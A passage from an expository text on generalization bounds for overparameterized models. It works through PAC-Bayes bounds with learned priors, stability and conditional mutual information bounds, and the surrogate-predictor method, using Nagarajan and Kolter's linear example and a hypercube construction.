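Working with functions instead of weights can lower the divergence but never raise it. Many weight vectors compute the same function, so a bound on weights may be looser because of differences that do not affect any prediction.

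The bound also follows the learning curve. The probability of all n labels is the product of each label's probability given the ones before it, so ln(1/P(C(S))) is roughly the sum of the error rates at sample sizes from 0 to n − 1. Dividing by n gives the average of these error rates. If the error falls as n^(−α), with α below 1, this average is about 1/(1 − α) times the current error, or twice the current error for α = 1/2. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove this under conditions on the posterior's predictions.

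They tested 19 architectures on two-class versions of the five image datasets, training each network to zero training error, mostly with Adam, a variant of SGD. The exponents of the measured learning curves clustered by dataset and correlated with the exponents of the bounds. The bound rose with the fraction of corrupted labels. On 1,000 images of Japanese characters, it also correctly ranked convolutional networks with average pooling, a way of combining neighbouring features, ahead of those with max pooling or no pooling.

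The computed values are not guarantees for these networks, because they rely on two approximations with no proven error bounds. Valle-Pérez and Louis replaced each network with a Gaussian process that describes it at infinite width, and then approximated the marginal likelihood. The infinite-width approximation also cannot show how generalization depends on width. The computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples.

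Applying the bound to SGD also requires SGD's output to resemble a draw from the posterior. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which the two are close, but they differ greatly in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. If we draw a million weights from a standard Gaussian and keep only draws that fit the 1,000 training examples, the resulting classifier gets about 46% of new examples wrong, while gradient descent gets 0.004% wrong. The bound is close to 50%, which is right for the posterior but uninformative about gradient descent.

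### Which priors Nagarajan and Kolter rule out

Nagarajan and Kolter's negative result on PAC-Bayes bounds for a deterministic classifier holds for any prior P, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution and the algorithm, and for any posterior that depends on the learned hypothesis. But P must be the same for every sample, because the proof uses the same divergence term for the sample S and the reversed sample S′.

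A prior trained on part of the sample is different for S and S′, so the proof does not apply to it. That does not mean that the bound is good. Suppose we randomize the linear classifier by adding Gaussian noise of variance 1/8 to each of its million noise weights. It then scores about 4 ± 2.2 on new examples and gets about 4% of them wrong. The noise weights have variance 0.032 across samples, so the smallest average divergence that any fixed prior can achieve is

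(1,000,000/2) · ln(1 + 0.032/0.125) ≈ 114,000,

or 114 for each of the 1,000 examples. If the prior may depend on the first 500 examples, the divergence drops to about 60,000, but only 500 examples remain to evaluate the bound. That is 120 per example, and the bound is as vacuous as before. Splitting the sample cannot help because every example adds the same amount of noise to the weights.

Dziugaite and colleagues therefore changed the example to resemble SGD with a shrinking step size. They used 100 examples and gave the t-th a step of 1/t, so the first 24 supply 98% of the variance in the noise weights. They studied a linear PAC-Bayes bound, in which the divergence appears without a square root or a logarithm. This bound exceeds 1 on average for any prior fixed in advance, even one chosen with knowledge of the distribution. With the best prior that depends on the first 24 examples, the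 bound is about 0.15.

A learned prior improves the linear bound when it reduces the divergence by enough to make up for the smaller evaluation set. This requires a training procedure in which some examples influence the final weights much more than others.

### Learned priors and validation sets

Training on one part of the data and evaluating on the rest looks like ordinary validation. In the MNIST example, the network at the centre of the learned prior has the same test error as Q, 1.04%, so we could skip PAC-Bayes and test that network on the 30,000 images in S₂. The right side of a test-set bound has no divergence term, only ln(1/δ)/n₂. If the network also got 1.27% of these images wrong, the bound at the same δ of 0.025 would be 1.5%, slightly better than the 1.6% from PAC-Bayes.

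*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* makes the same criticism of the CIFAR-10 results, where it considers the method equivalent to a train/test split with extra complexity.

One practical advantage of PAC-Bayes is that S₂ can also train the final predictor. This would invalidate a test-set bound, but the PAC-Bayes bound stays valid because it holds for every Q at once. In practice the gain is small and comes with a looser bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues centred a prior on a 15-layer network trained on half of CIFAR-10, and this network had a test error of 16.9%. One of their training objectives let Q move far enough from the prior to reduce the error to 16.2%, but the bound was 27.1%. Another kept Q so close to the prior that the error stayed at 16.9%, and the bound was 19.5%.

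As Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge, a test-set bound certifies that a classifier generalizes but does not explain why. Similarly, a bound with a learned prior does not explain why what the network learned from S₁ generalizes, because it accounts only for the step from the prior to the final predictor. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% is much looser, but it accounts for everything the network learned after its random initialization.

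A learned prior can show how much the first examples determine the result of training. Dziugaite and colleagues measured this by running SGD twice from the same initial weights, once on all the data and once on only the first part, which both runs processed identically. As that part grew, the two runs' final weights became much more alike, which suggests that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training.

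They also divided the squared distance between the two solutions by the number of examples left for evaluation, since this ratio controls the bound when the variances are fixed. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the ratio was smallest when the first part contained less than 10% of the data, while a fully connected network needed more than 20%. A bound with such a prior does not explain what the network learned from those early examples, but it explains why training on the remaining 80 or 90% did not cause overfitting.

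## Stability and conditional mutual information

Algorithmic stability and conditional mutual information consider training examples one at a time, whereas a prior trained on part of the sample shows the combined effect of the remaining examples on the final network. Stability measures how much the trained network changes when we replace one training example, and conditional mutual information measures how well the network reveals which examples it was trained on. Neither method needs a hypothesis class, and Nagarajan and Kolter named stability as a promising alternative to uniform convergence.

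### The replace-one identity

Let S contain the examples z₁, …, z_n. Write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample in which a fresh draw from D replaces zᵢ, and h⁽ⁱ⁾ for the hypothesis that the algorithm returns on S⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

E[L_D(h_S) − L_S(h_S)] = (1/n) Σ E[ loss(h⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) − loss(h_S, zᵢ) ].

By definition, the second terms average to the expected empirical risk. In the first terms, h⁽ⁱ⁾ was trained without zᵢ, so zᵢ is a fresh example for it. Since S⁽ⁱ⁾ has the same distribution as S, the average loss of h⁽ⁱ⁾ on zᵢ is the expected risk. For every algorithm and every distribution, the expected generalization gap is therefore exactly the average rise in loss on a training example when another example replaces it in the training set.

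Stability-based bounds limit the right-hand side. An algorithm has average stability β if the loss on the replaced example changes by at most β on average over samples. Uniform stability, which Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced in 2002, is much stricter. It requires the expected loss to change by at most β for any two samples that differ in one example and for every possible test example, where the expectation is only over the algorithm's randomness. Either property limits the expected gap to β.

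Theorists usually prove uniform stability because they can do so without knowing the data distribution D. But the stability bound β must then hold for every possible sample, including samples with random labels. If a training procedure can memorize random labels on CIFAR-10, its β is therefore at least about 0.9, and the same β applies when it trains on true labels.

### Gradient descent

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that SGD is uniformly stable if it does not train for too long. Suppose that the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, that its slope is at most G, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most M. If SGD takes T steps of sizes α₁, …, α_T, each at most 2/M, then

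β ≤ (2G²/n)(α₁ + … + α_T).

The proof compares two runs of SGD that make the same random choices on samples differing in one example. In most steps, both runs use the same example, and a gradient step on a convex loss does not move the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs, and the distance between the weights then grows by at most 2αG, because each run moves by at most αG. Adding up the steps bounds the final distance, and multiplying that bound by G bounds the difference in loss.

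With G = 1, 50,000 examples, steps of 0.01 and ten passes through the data, the bound is 0.2. It would also be 0.2 for five million examples, because ten passes would take a hundred times as many steps. For a fixed number of passes, the bound shrinks as n grows only if the step size shrinks too. If the loss also has curvature of at least κ everywhere, as a convex loss does with weight decay, β is at most 2G²/(κn) however long training lasts. This result requires a constant step size of at most 1/M and weights that are kept in a bounded region.

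Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + αM. Hardt and colleagues use the fact that SGD normally takes many steps before it first meets the example that differs, and that by then the steps may be small. For losses between 0 and 1 and step sizes of at most c/t at step t, they prove

β ≤ ((1 + 1/q)/(n − 1)) · (2cG²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)), where q = Mc.

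This bound is very sensitive to M. With 50,000 examples, 500,000 steps and G = c = 1, the bound is 0.04 for M = 1 and 3.6 for M = 10. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* objects that stability bounds need such constants to hold for all weights, and that no such constants are available for non-convex losses. The objection is fair for deep networks, where the slope with respect to one layer's weights depends on the size of the other layers' weights. The paper replaces the global constants with quantities measured along the training run.

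Hardt and colleagues conclude that fast training is enough by itself to prevent overfitting. But Zhang and colleagues found that networks needed only a little longer to fit random labels than true ones, which limits how far fast training can explain the results on real images.

Stability has given better results for networks with smooth activations. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it yields an excess risk of order n^(−1/2) for shallow networks in regression. The proofs use the fact that the training objective becomes closer to convex as the network gets wider. More recent work extends the approach to deep networks for classification.

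### The linear classifier

The identity gives the exact generalization gap for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, with 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. Replacing a training example lowers that example's score from about 36 to about 4, but the classifier still misclassifies it only about 4 times in 100,000. The average change in the zero-one loss is therefore about 0.00004, which equals the gap.

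But this calculation does not explain anything new. To find the loss on an example left out of training, we had to work out how a new example's score is distributed, which is a direct analysis of the risk. For any interpolating predictor, the second term of the identity is zero, so the identity only equates the expected risk with the expected loss on a left-out example.

A useful stability argument would need an easier way to bound the change in loss, and the obvious ways fail here. Uniform stability of the zero-one loss is 1, because of the noise-reversed copies of training examples. We can instead apply the theorem for convex losses to the loss that the algorithm minimizes, which is minus the score. Its slope is the length of the input, about √32, and training takes n steps of size 1. The bound is then 2 × 32 = 64, only twice the true gap of 36 − 4 = 32, so stability describes the algorithm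 well for this loss.

The difficulty is in getting from scores to errors, for which the ramp loss is a standard tool. It is 1 for scores below zero, falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin γ, and is never smaller than the zero-one loss. A drop of 32 in the score raises the ramp loss by at most 32/γ. The best choice is γ = 36, the largest margin at which the training loss is still zero, but it bounds the error rate only by 0.89, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. The argument fails because it would be equally valid if the scores had dropped from 32 to 0.

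### Interpolating noisy labels

Noisy labels cause a more basic difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues write that stability methods "appear to be inapplicable in the interpolation regime", and the identity shows why. Suppose the labels contain noise of variance σ² and the loss is the squared error. An interpolating predictor has zero loss on zᵢ, but a predictor trained without zᵢ has an average loss of at least σ² there, because its prediction doesn't depend on the noise in that label. The average change in loss is therefore at least σ² for every interpolating algorithm, however much data it has. Similarly, if a random 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier that fits them all cannot have an average stability below 10%.

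This rules out any proof that the gap goes to zero, but under benign overfitting the gap is about σ². A stability bound could still show that the risk tends to σ² if it had no extra constant factor. The sharpest norm-based bounds for interpolating predictors have none.

*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* tries to separate the cases that stability explains from those that it does not. It follows the difference between two predictors trained on neighbouring samples and assumes that each training step multiplies this difference by at most a_t and adds at most b_t. Unrolling the recursion gives a certificate,

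Σ b_t × (product of all later a's),

which bounds the gap when it is small. Small expansions matter over a long run, since 500 steps that each stretch the difference by 1% multiply an early difference by 145. A second theorem asserts that for some interpolating rules with small excess risk the certificate cannot be small. The proof sketch relies on benign overfitting in linear regression, where replacing one example can move the predictor noticeably in directions that hardly affect the risk.

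The negative theorem agrees with what the identity implies for noisy labels. The experiments, which use linear regression with 256 examples and 512 coordinates, are less informative. When the step size rose eightfold, so did the certificate, from 0.0056 to 0.0448, but test error stayed at 0.060. Training error was about 0.065, slightly above the noise variance of 0.0625, so these runs were far from interpolation and had no generalization gap to explain. Randomly permuting the labels changed neither the certificate nor the test error.

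### Recognizing the training examples

Another measure of dependence is the mutual information I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. With natural logarithms, the result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2, or about 0.69, of information. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for losses between 0 and 1, the absolute value of the expected gap is at most √(I(h_S; S)/(2n)). But a single example with continuous coordinates carries infinite information, so the bound can be infinite for an algorithm that reveals even one of its training examples.

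Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this problem with a version of the ghost sample. Draw 2n examples from D and arrange them in a table Z with n rows and two columns. In each row, toss a fair coin Uᵢ to decide which example goes into the training sample. The other is the ghost. Then show someone the table and the learned hypothesis, but not the coins. The conditional mutual information,

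CMI = I(h_S; U | Z),

measures how much this person learns about the coins. It is 0 if the algorithm ignores its data and n ln 2 if the output gives away every coin. An algorithm that reveals k of its examples and nothing else has a CMI of k ln 2, even if the examples are continuous.

For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove two bounds:

|E[L_D(h_S) − L_S(h_S)]| ≤ √(2 · CMI/n),

E[L_D(h_S)] ≤ 2 E[L_S(h_S)] + 3 · CMI/n.

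The second bound is better when the training error is close to zero. If 10 of the 10,000 training examples always determine the hypothesis, the CMI is at most 10 ln(20,000) ≈ 99. The first bound is then 14%, and the second is 3% if the hypothesis makes no training errors.

Randomized algorithms can also have a low CMI. An algorithm satisfies a form of differential privacy if replacing one example changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most 1.15. Its CMI is then at most 0.01n, and its expected gap is at most 14 points. For any class of VC dimension V, some algorithm that minimizes the training error has a CMI of at most V ln n + 2.

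These bounds depend on the algorithm and the distribution, not on a hypothesis class, so Nagarajan and Kolter's argument does not apply to them. But they control only averages. An algorithm that ignores its data 99% of the time and memorizes all of it the other 1% has a CMI of about 0.01n ln 2. A small CMI therefore cannot guarantee that bad runs are much rarer than CMI/n.

### Predictions instead of weights

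For deterministic training, the CMI of the weights is usually as large as it can be, because different coin tosses give different weights and so the weights identify the training set. In the linear example, the scores are enough to identify it, since the training example in each row scores about 36 and the ghost about 4. The CMI is therefore n ln 2, and the first bound is √(2 ln 2) = 1.18.

Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore measure only the information in the predictions. Let Fᵢ be the pair of predictions on the two examples in row i. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove

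|E[L_D(h_S) − L_S(h_S)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ E_Z √(2 · I(Fᵢ; Uᵢ)),

where I is computed with the table held fixed. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) had already split up the information in a similar way for weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that taking one row at a time gives the tightest bound of its family. It is also the easiest to estimate, because it compares two predictions with one coin.

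Measuring the information in the predictions rather than the weights leaves out information that has no effect on the error rate. For example, a threshold classifier on a line could store its entire training set in the far decimal places of the threshold. The threshold would then reveal all the training data, but the predictions would barely change. Steinke and Zakynthinou propose another variant, evaluated CMI, which measures the information in the losses and connects CMI to uniform stability.

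In the linear example, the predicted labels hide the coins almost completely. Both labels in a row are normally correct, and the coin shows only when the ghost is misclassified. Limiting the information by how rarely this happens gives a bound of about 1% at most:

| Measure for the linear classifier | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|
| Average change in zero-one loss | 0.00004 (exact) |
| Uniform stability of zero-one loss | 1 |
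| Change in score, through the ramp loss | 0.89 |
| Information in the weights or the scores | 1.18 |
| Information in the predicted labels | at most about 0.01 |

Like the exact stability calculation, the last row needed the error rate on ghost examples, which is the risk.

The prediction-based bound gives useful numbers for real networks. Harutyunyan and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. The expected gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. At every sample size they tried, the bound was about three times the gap. When they trained networks to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s, the bound was non-vacuous with only 75 training examples. On that task, a network with 3 million weights gave much the same results as one with 200,000.

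They also compared it with a bound based on the weights, which requires training with added Gaussian noise. After one pass through the CIFAR-10 images, the gap was about 0.02, the prediction-based bound was 0.1 and the weight-based bound was 0.45. The prediction-based bound can still be large early in training, when the gap is tiny.

Part of the looseness comes from the square root. If a two-class classifier makes no training errors and gets each ghost wrong with probability 5%, each row carries 0.05 ln 2 of information and the bound is 26%. Estimating the bound also requires labelled ghost examples and repeated training with different coin tosses. Anyone with those examples could measure the test error directly, so the bound is mainly useful for studying why an algorithm generalizes. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024) extends the framework to measures of dependence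 other than mutual information.

### Convex problems where information bounds fail

The coins can be inferred from predictions unless the predictions are coarse, like class labels. With real-valued losses, an information bound can fail even on an easy convex problem. Suppose each input x has a million coordinates, each +0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability, and the loss is (1 − w·x)/2, with the length of w at most 1. SGD starts from zero and runs once through 10,000 examples with steps of 0.01. Each step adds 0.005x to the weights, so w·x is about 0.005 on a training example and 0 on a new one, each give or take 0.0005.

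The average loss is 0.4975 on training examples and 0.5 on new ones, a gap of 0.0025. The stability bound for convex losses is 0.005. But in nearly every row of the table, the example with the smaller loss is the training example, so the losses reveal all the coins and the information bound is 1.18. Mutual information depends on how reliably we can tell a training example from its ghost, and not on how much their losses differ. (There is nothing to learn in this problem, since every w has a risk of 0.5, but the gap is still a fair test of the bounds.)

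In 2023, Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues proved more generally that for gradient descent on convex losses with bounded slope, neither mutual information nor CMI can establish the best possible rate of convergence, although stability arguments can. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, the usual way to make the information finite, does not help. Ziqiao Wang and Yongyi Mao responded later that year with bounds that combine information with a form of stability, so that a change in the output counts for less when it barely affects the loss.

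## Bounding risk through a surrogate predictor

Adding Gaussian noise to trained weights can make an information bound finite, but the bound then applies to the noisy predictor, so a second argument has to connect the noisy predictor to the trained one. Negrea and colleagues generalized this two-step argument into the surrogate method. The surrogate exists only in the proof, so it may depend on the sample, on extra random draws and on things nobody can observe, such as the distribution D or the noise in each label.

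### Uniform convergence when the problem grows

Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved in 1933 that, as a sample of numbers grows, the fraction below t approaches the true probability for every t at once. Statisticians now call a class of hypotheses Glivenko–Cantelli if, with the class and the distribution fixed, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk in the class tends to zero as the sample size n grows.

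Letting the sample size n grow while the hypothesis class and distribution stay fixed does not suit overparameterized learning. Linear classifiers with a million coordinates form a Glivenko–Cantelli class, but the guarantee only becomes useful when n is well above a million, and by then the problem is no longer overparameterized. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the distribution also changes with n, because the signal vector has length 1/√n.

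Negrea and colleagues therefore define the property for a sequence of problems, with a distribution D_n and a class H_n for each sample size. The sequence has the structural Glivenko–Cantelli property if

E[ sup over h in H_n of |L_{D_n}(h) − L_S(h)| ] → 0 as n → ∞,

where S contains n examples from D_n. For losses between 0 and 1, this means that large gaps anywhere in the class become improbable. Linear classifiers with 1,000n coordinates do not have this property on Nagarajan and Kolter's data, although every class in the sequence is Glivenko–Cantelli in the ordinary sense.

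### Splitting the gap into three parts

Let h̃ be any surrogate. Adding and subtracting its risk and its empirical risk gives

L_D(h_S) − L_S(h_S) = [L_D(h_S) − L_D(h̃)] + [L_D(h̃) − L_S(h̃)] + [L_S(h̃) − L_S(h_S)].

The identity holds for every h̃, so all the work lies in choosing one for which we can bound each bracket:

- The risk difference, L_D(h_S) − L_D(h̃), is small if the learned predictor does about as well as the surrogate on new data.
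- The surrogate's gap, L_D(h̃) − L_S(h̃), is small if the surrogate belongs to a class with uniform convergence.
- The empirical difference, L_S(h̃) − L_S(h_S), is small if the surrogate fits the training sample nearly as well as the learned predictor. When h_S interpolates, this is just the surrogate's empirical risk.

Only the surrogate's gap involves a supremum over a class. The risk difference and the empirical difference compare only the learned predictor and its surrogate, and the empirical difference uses only the sample that produced them. The learned predictor can therefore fail completely on another, equally likely sample without affecting the bound. If the surrogates belong to classes with the structural Glivenko–Cantelli property, and both differences tend to zero on average, then the learned predictor's average gap also tends to zero.

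A surrogate very close to h_S will usually have the same problems with uniform convergence, while a much simpler one may fit the sample worse or have a different risk from h_S. Negrea and colleagues describe the surrogate as accepting higher empirical risk in exchange for control of the generalization gap.

An obvious surrogate for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier is the same classifier without its noise weights. This surrogate makes no errors, so its generalization gap and the empirical difference are both zero, and the risk difference is the entire risk of h_S. Their objection to deleting the noise weights therefore still applies, because we have yet to show that those weights do little harm on new data.

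### Forgetting part of the data

Negrea and colleagues show how to choose a surrogate that removes the risk difference. They start with some partial information F about the training data, such as a rounded version of each input. The surrogate is a randomized predictor that draws its hypothesis from Q, the conditional distribution of h_S given F. This is equivalent to keeping F, redrawing the rest of the sample from its conditional distribution given F, and retraining.

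The risk of Q is the average risk of the hypotheses it draws, so L_D(Q) = E[L_D(h_S) | F]. Averaging over F gives

E[L_D(Q)] = E[L_D(h_S)].

The expected risk difference is therefore exactly zero, whatever information we keep. For an interpolating predictor this leaves

E[L_D(h_S)] = E[L_D(Q) − L_S(Q)] + E[L_S(Q)].

The same step fails for the empirical risk because h_S depends on S. Conditioning on F removes some of this dependence, so the surrogate may make errors on examples that h_S fitted.

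Neither extreme choice of F helps. If F contains the whole sample and training is deterministic, Q always returns h_S, so the empirical difference is zero and the surrogate's gap is the original gap. If F contains nothing, Q is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on S. Its expected gap is zero, but its expected empirical risk equals the expected risk of h_S, so the empirical difference is, in expectation, the original gap. A useful F must leave out enough information about the sample for uniform convergence to work, while giving Q an empirical risk that we can bound without already knowing the original gap.

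### Opposite corners of a hypercube

Negrea and colleagues use a discrete variant of Nagarajan and Kolter's artificial learner to show that an intermediate choice can succeed. Each input is a string of 2d bits with a fixed correct label, and all strings are equally likely. The learner returns a classifier that is wrong at the antipodes of its n training examples (the strings obtained by flipping every bit of an example) and right everywhere else.

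With 2d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the classifier is wrong on at most a million of about 10³⁰ inputs, so its risk is at most 8 × 10⁻²⁵. It fits the training data perfectly unless two training examples are antipodes (probability about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹). But flipping every bit of every training input gives a sample that is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. By the argument about mirrored pairs, any fixed class that usually contains the learned classifier has a largest two-sided gap of almost 1.

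The surrogate discards the last k bits of each training example. Suppose the strings have four bits, k = 2, and one training example is 1011. The learned classifier is wrong at the antipode, 0100. The surrogate keeps only the example's first two bits, 10, which imply that the error begins with 01. It therefore places the error at 0100, 0101, 0110 or 0111 with equal probability, so it is wrong at 0100 a quarter of the time instead of always.

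In general, forgetting k bits spreads each error evenly over 2^k inputs. With 100 bits and k = 20, the surrogate typically gets each flipped training example wrong with probability about one in a million. It is still almost always right on the original sample. The error that comes from a training example cannot occur at that example, because the bits the surrogate keeps are all flipped, and each of the other 999,999 errors occurs there with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

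What remains is to bound the gap for all surrogates at once. The kept bits determine the surrogate, so there are at most 2^((2d−k)n) of them. None is wrong on any input with probability above n/2^k, a value that could be approached only if all n examples shared their kept bits. A finite-class argument for losses of at most n/2^k then gives a bound proportional to

(n/2^k) · √(2d − k).

The factor n inside the logarithm of the class size cancels the n in the sample size, and the bound is then small because the losses are small. The table's third column gives the value of Negrea and colleagues' bound for 100 bits and a million examples. The last column uses a sharper count, explained below.

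| Bits forgotten | Bits kept | Theorem | Sharper count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 14 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 30 | 70 | 0.013 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 60 | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹² |

The theorem's bound is vacuous until k reaches 24. Beyond that it falls by nearly half with each further bit.

Most of the bound is slack, because a typical sample cannot make the surrogates as bad as the theorem allows. If no two examples in the evaluation sample share their kept bits, each of the surrogate's n errors is spread over a region that contains at most one of those examples, and so adds at most 2^(−k) to the expected number of mistakes. The empirical risk of every surrogate is therefore at most n · 2^(−k)/n = 2^(−k). For k = 20, the chance that some pair among a million examples shares all 80 kept bits is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so the condition almost always holds. By this calculation, forgetting ten bits is enough to reduce the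 largest gap to about 0.001.

### Bounds that rise and fall with the dimension

Many models improve as they get larger, become much worse around the size at which they can first fit the training data exactly, and then improve again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Negrea and colleagues find a similar curve in their bound for the hypercube, although the learner never changes.

The curve comes from combining two proofs. When there are far fewer possible inputs than examples, uniform convergence works for the class of all classifiers, because the sample shows the frequency of every input accurately. The average of the largest gap is at most ½√(2^(2d)/n), which grows with the dimension. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, this proof fails but the surrogate proof works, and it improves as the dimension grows because there are more bits to forget. With a million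 examples and a surrogate that forgets half of the bits, the bounds on the gap are roughly:

| Bits in each input | All classifiers | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | vacuous |
| 20 | 0.5 | vacuous |
| 40 | vacuous | vacuous |
| 50 | vacuous | 0.25 |
| 60 | vacuous | 0.009 |

The better of the two bounds rises, stays above 1 for a while and then falls. The same happens if we hold the dimension fixed and increase n. The surrogate bound gets worse with more data until it becomes vacuous, and the bound for all classifiers drops below 1 only once n exceeds a quarter of the number of possible inputs.

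The true gap has no such peak. The classifier mislabels a fresh input if any of the n training examples is its antipode, and a training input if any of the other n − 1 is. These two probabilities differ by at most 2^(−2d), so the expected gap is tiny at every sample size. In low dimensions the classifier is useless, since nearly every input is the antipode of some training example, but its training error is just as high as its risk. The peak in the bound therefore shows only where neither proof works, and is not evidence about why the test error of real networks sometimes has a peak.

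### The linear classifier with most of its noise forgotten

The same recipe works on Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, with 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates. Let the surrogate remember the labels and the first 31,250 noise coordinates of each training example, and redraw the rest. The remembered coordinates hold 1/32 of the noise, so an example's own noise now adds about 1 to its score instead of 32:

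| Example | Learned classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example | 36 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 |
| Training example with noise reversed | −28 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |

The surrogate gets about 0.1% of the reversed sample wrong, whereas the learned classifier gets all of it wrong. The remembered weights could cause slightly more errors if their effect were concentrated on a few examples instead. To make the surrogate fail on an example, they have to lower that example's score by about 4 or 5, and their total length limits this to a few percent of the examples in a typical sample. The largest gap over all typical surrogates is therefore at most about 5 percentage points. Remembering only 3,125 coordinates reduces it to about 0.1 points.

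This is a uniform convergence argument for a classifier on which the margin and standard Rademacher bounds were vacuous. But it does not make the problem easier, because bounding the surrogate's empirical risk requires knowing that the redrawn noise changes a score of 5 by only about ±1. The same variance calculation, applied to a new example's score of 4, gives the learned classifier's risk directly.

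### What the examples do not settle

The same objection applies more strongly to the hypercube example. Counting the classifier's errors bounds its risk at 8 × 10⁻²⁵ without any surrogate. The surrogate's expected empirical risk is almost exactly the same number and comes from the same count, so the uniform convergence argument only makes the bound looser. The example still works as a counterexample, because it shows that uniform convergence over surrogates can control the risk of a predictor that lies outside every class with a good two-sided bound. But it gives no reason to prefer the method when a direct calculation is available.

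The guarantee also holds only on average over samples. For a particular sample, the learned predictor may have a higher risk than the typical predictor that shares its kept information, and conditioning cancels these differences only across samples. Even if the average risk is at most 0.013, up to 13% of samples could lead to a risk above 10%.

The recipe also gives no rule for choosing what to forget. In the hypercube every bit plays the same role, and in the linear example we know which coordinates are noise. For a network trained on photographs, nobody knows which details of the training images it could forget without changing its behaviour on the rest. Even with a good candidate, computing Q would require sampling new images that agree with the kept information, which requires knowing D. Work on trained networks has therefore built surrogates in other ways. For example, *Bound to Disagree*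 (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) compares an unmodified network with a separately certified model on unlabelled data.

In their other main example, in linear regression, Negrea and colleagues change the label noise instead of forgetting input bits. Bartlett and colleagues similarly divide a predictor into a simple part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that fits noise harmlessly. Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that the regression argument recovers the known result for the least-norm interpolant, but object that it does not identify low norm as the reason for good generalization. It also does not predict how badly other low-norm interpolants can do. Their own bound over interpolating predictors does both, but it assumes Gaussian inputs. Zhou and colleagues had earlier presented the two approaches as alternative ways around the same negative results.

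### Noisy surrogates for gradient descent

Adding Gaussian noise to the weights gives a surrogate without requiring a decision about which information matters. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) adds the noise only in the proof, so SGD runs unchanged while the analysis follows an imaginary copy with perturbed weights. The resulting bound depends on the variance of the gradients, on how much the gradients change when the weights along the path are perturbed, and on how sensitive the final output is to perturbation. Because the noise isn't part of training, the bound holds for all noise distributions at once and there is no noise level to tune. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) lets the shape of the noise depend on the run so far, which adds a term to the bound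 for any mismatch between the covariance of that noise and that of a reference noise.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, showed why adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not fix the information bounds for gradient descent. They credit Negrea and colleagues, among others, with formalizing the surrogate approach. For convex losses, they use noise of variance σ² and bound the generalization gap by the information bound for the noisy weights plus the average absolute changes the noise causes in risk and empirical risk. Without the absolute values, the bound would reduce to the original gap if the surrogate ignored the data or the noise were unlimited, just as it does in the conditioning recipe when everything is forgotten.

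They then constructed convex problems on which no value of σ works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. Each input is a string of random bits long enough that some coordinates are 0 in every training example. Gradient descent gives those coordinates noticeable weights and leaves the others almost at zero. One can therefore tell from the final weights which coordinates were always 0, and use them to distinguish training examples from fresh ones, which are almost never 0 in all of those places.

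The theorem concerns large n, but its formulas at n = 20 already show why noise cannot hide this. They give about 629 million coordinates, of which about 600 are 0 throughout the sample and receive weights of size 0.005. Noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.005 might hide these weights, but across all the coordinates it would add about 15,700 to the squared length of the weight vector, which must stay below 1 and directly raises the loss. To leave the loss nearly unchanged, σ must be below 0.00004, which is too small to hide the weights. As n grows, the bound stays above a positive constant for every σ, while the true gap falls as 1/√n.

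Haghifam and colleagues conclude that their result casts doubt on Gaussian surrogates in deep learning too. The evidence is indirect, because their construction needs the number of coordinates to grow exponentially with n. Gaussian surrogates have also given non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for real networks, and the theorem covers only noise that is equally strong in every direction.

### Projecting the weights before adding noise

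*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) uses a different surrogate that avoids some failures of this kind. To construct it, they multiply the trained weights by a random matrix that reduces them to a few numbers, add noise to those numbers, and map the result back to the original space. Their bound depends on the conditional mutual information of the compressed weights and on the average difference between the generalization gaps of the original and the surrogate, which combines their difference in risk with their difference in empirical risk.

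For losses of the form −L(w·x), with inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length at most R, they prove that the expected gap is at most

8LR/√n

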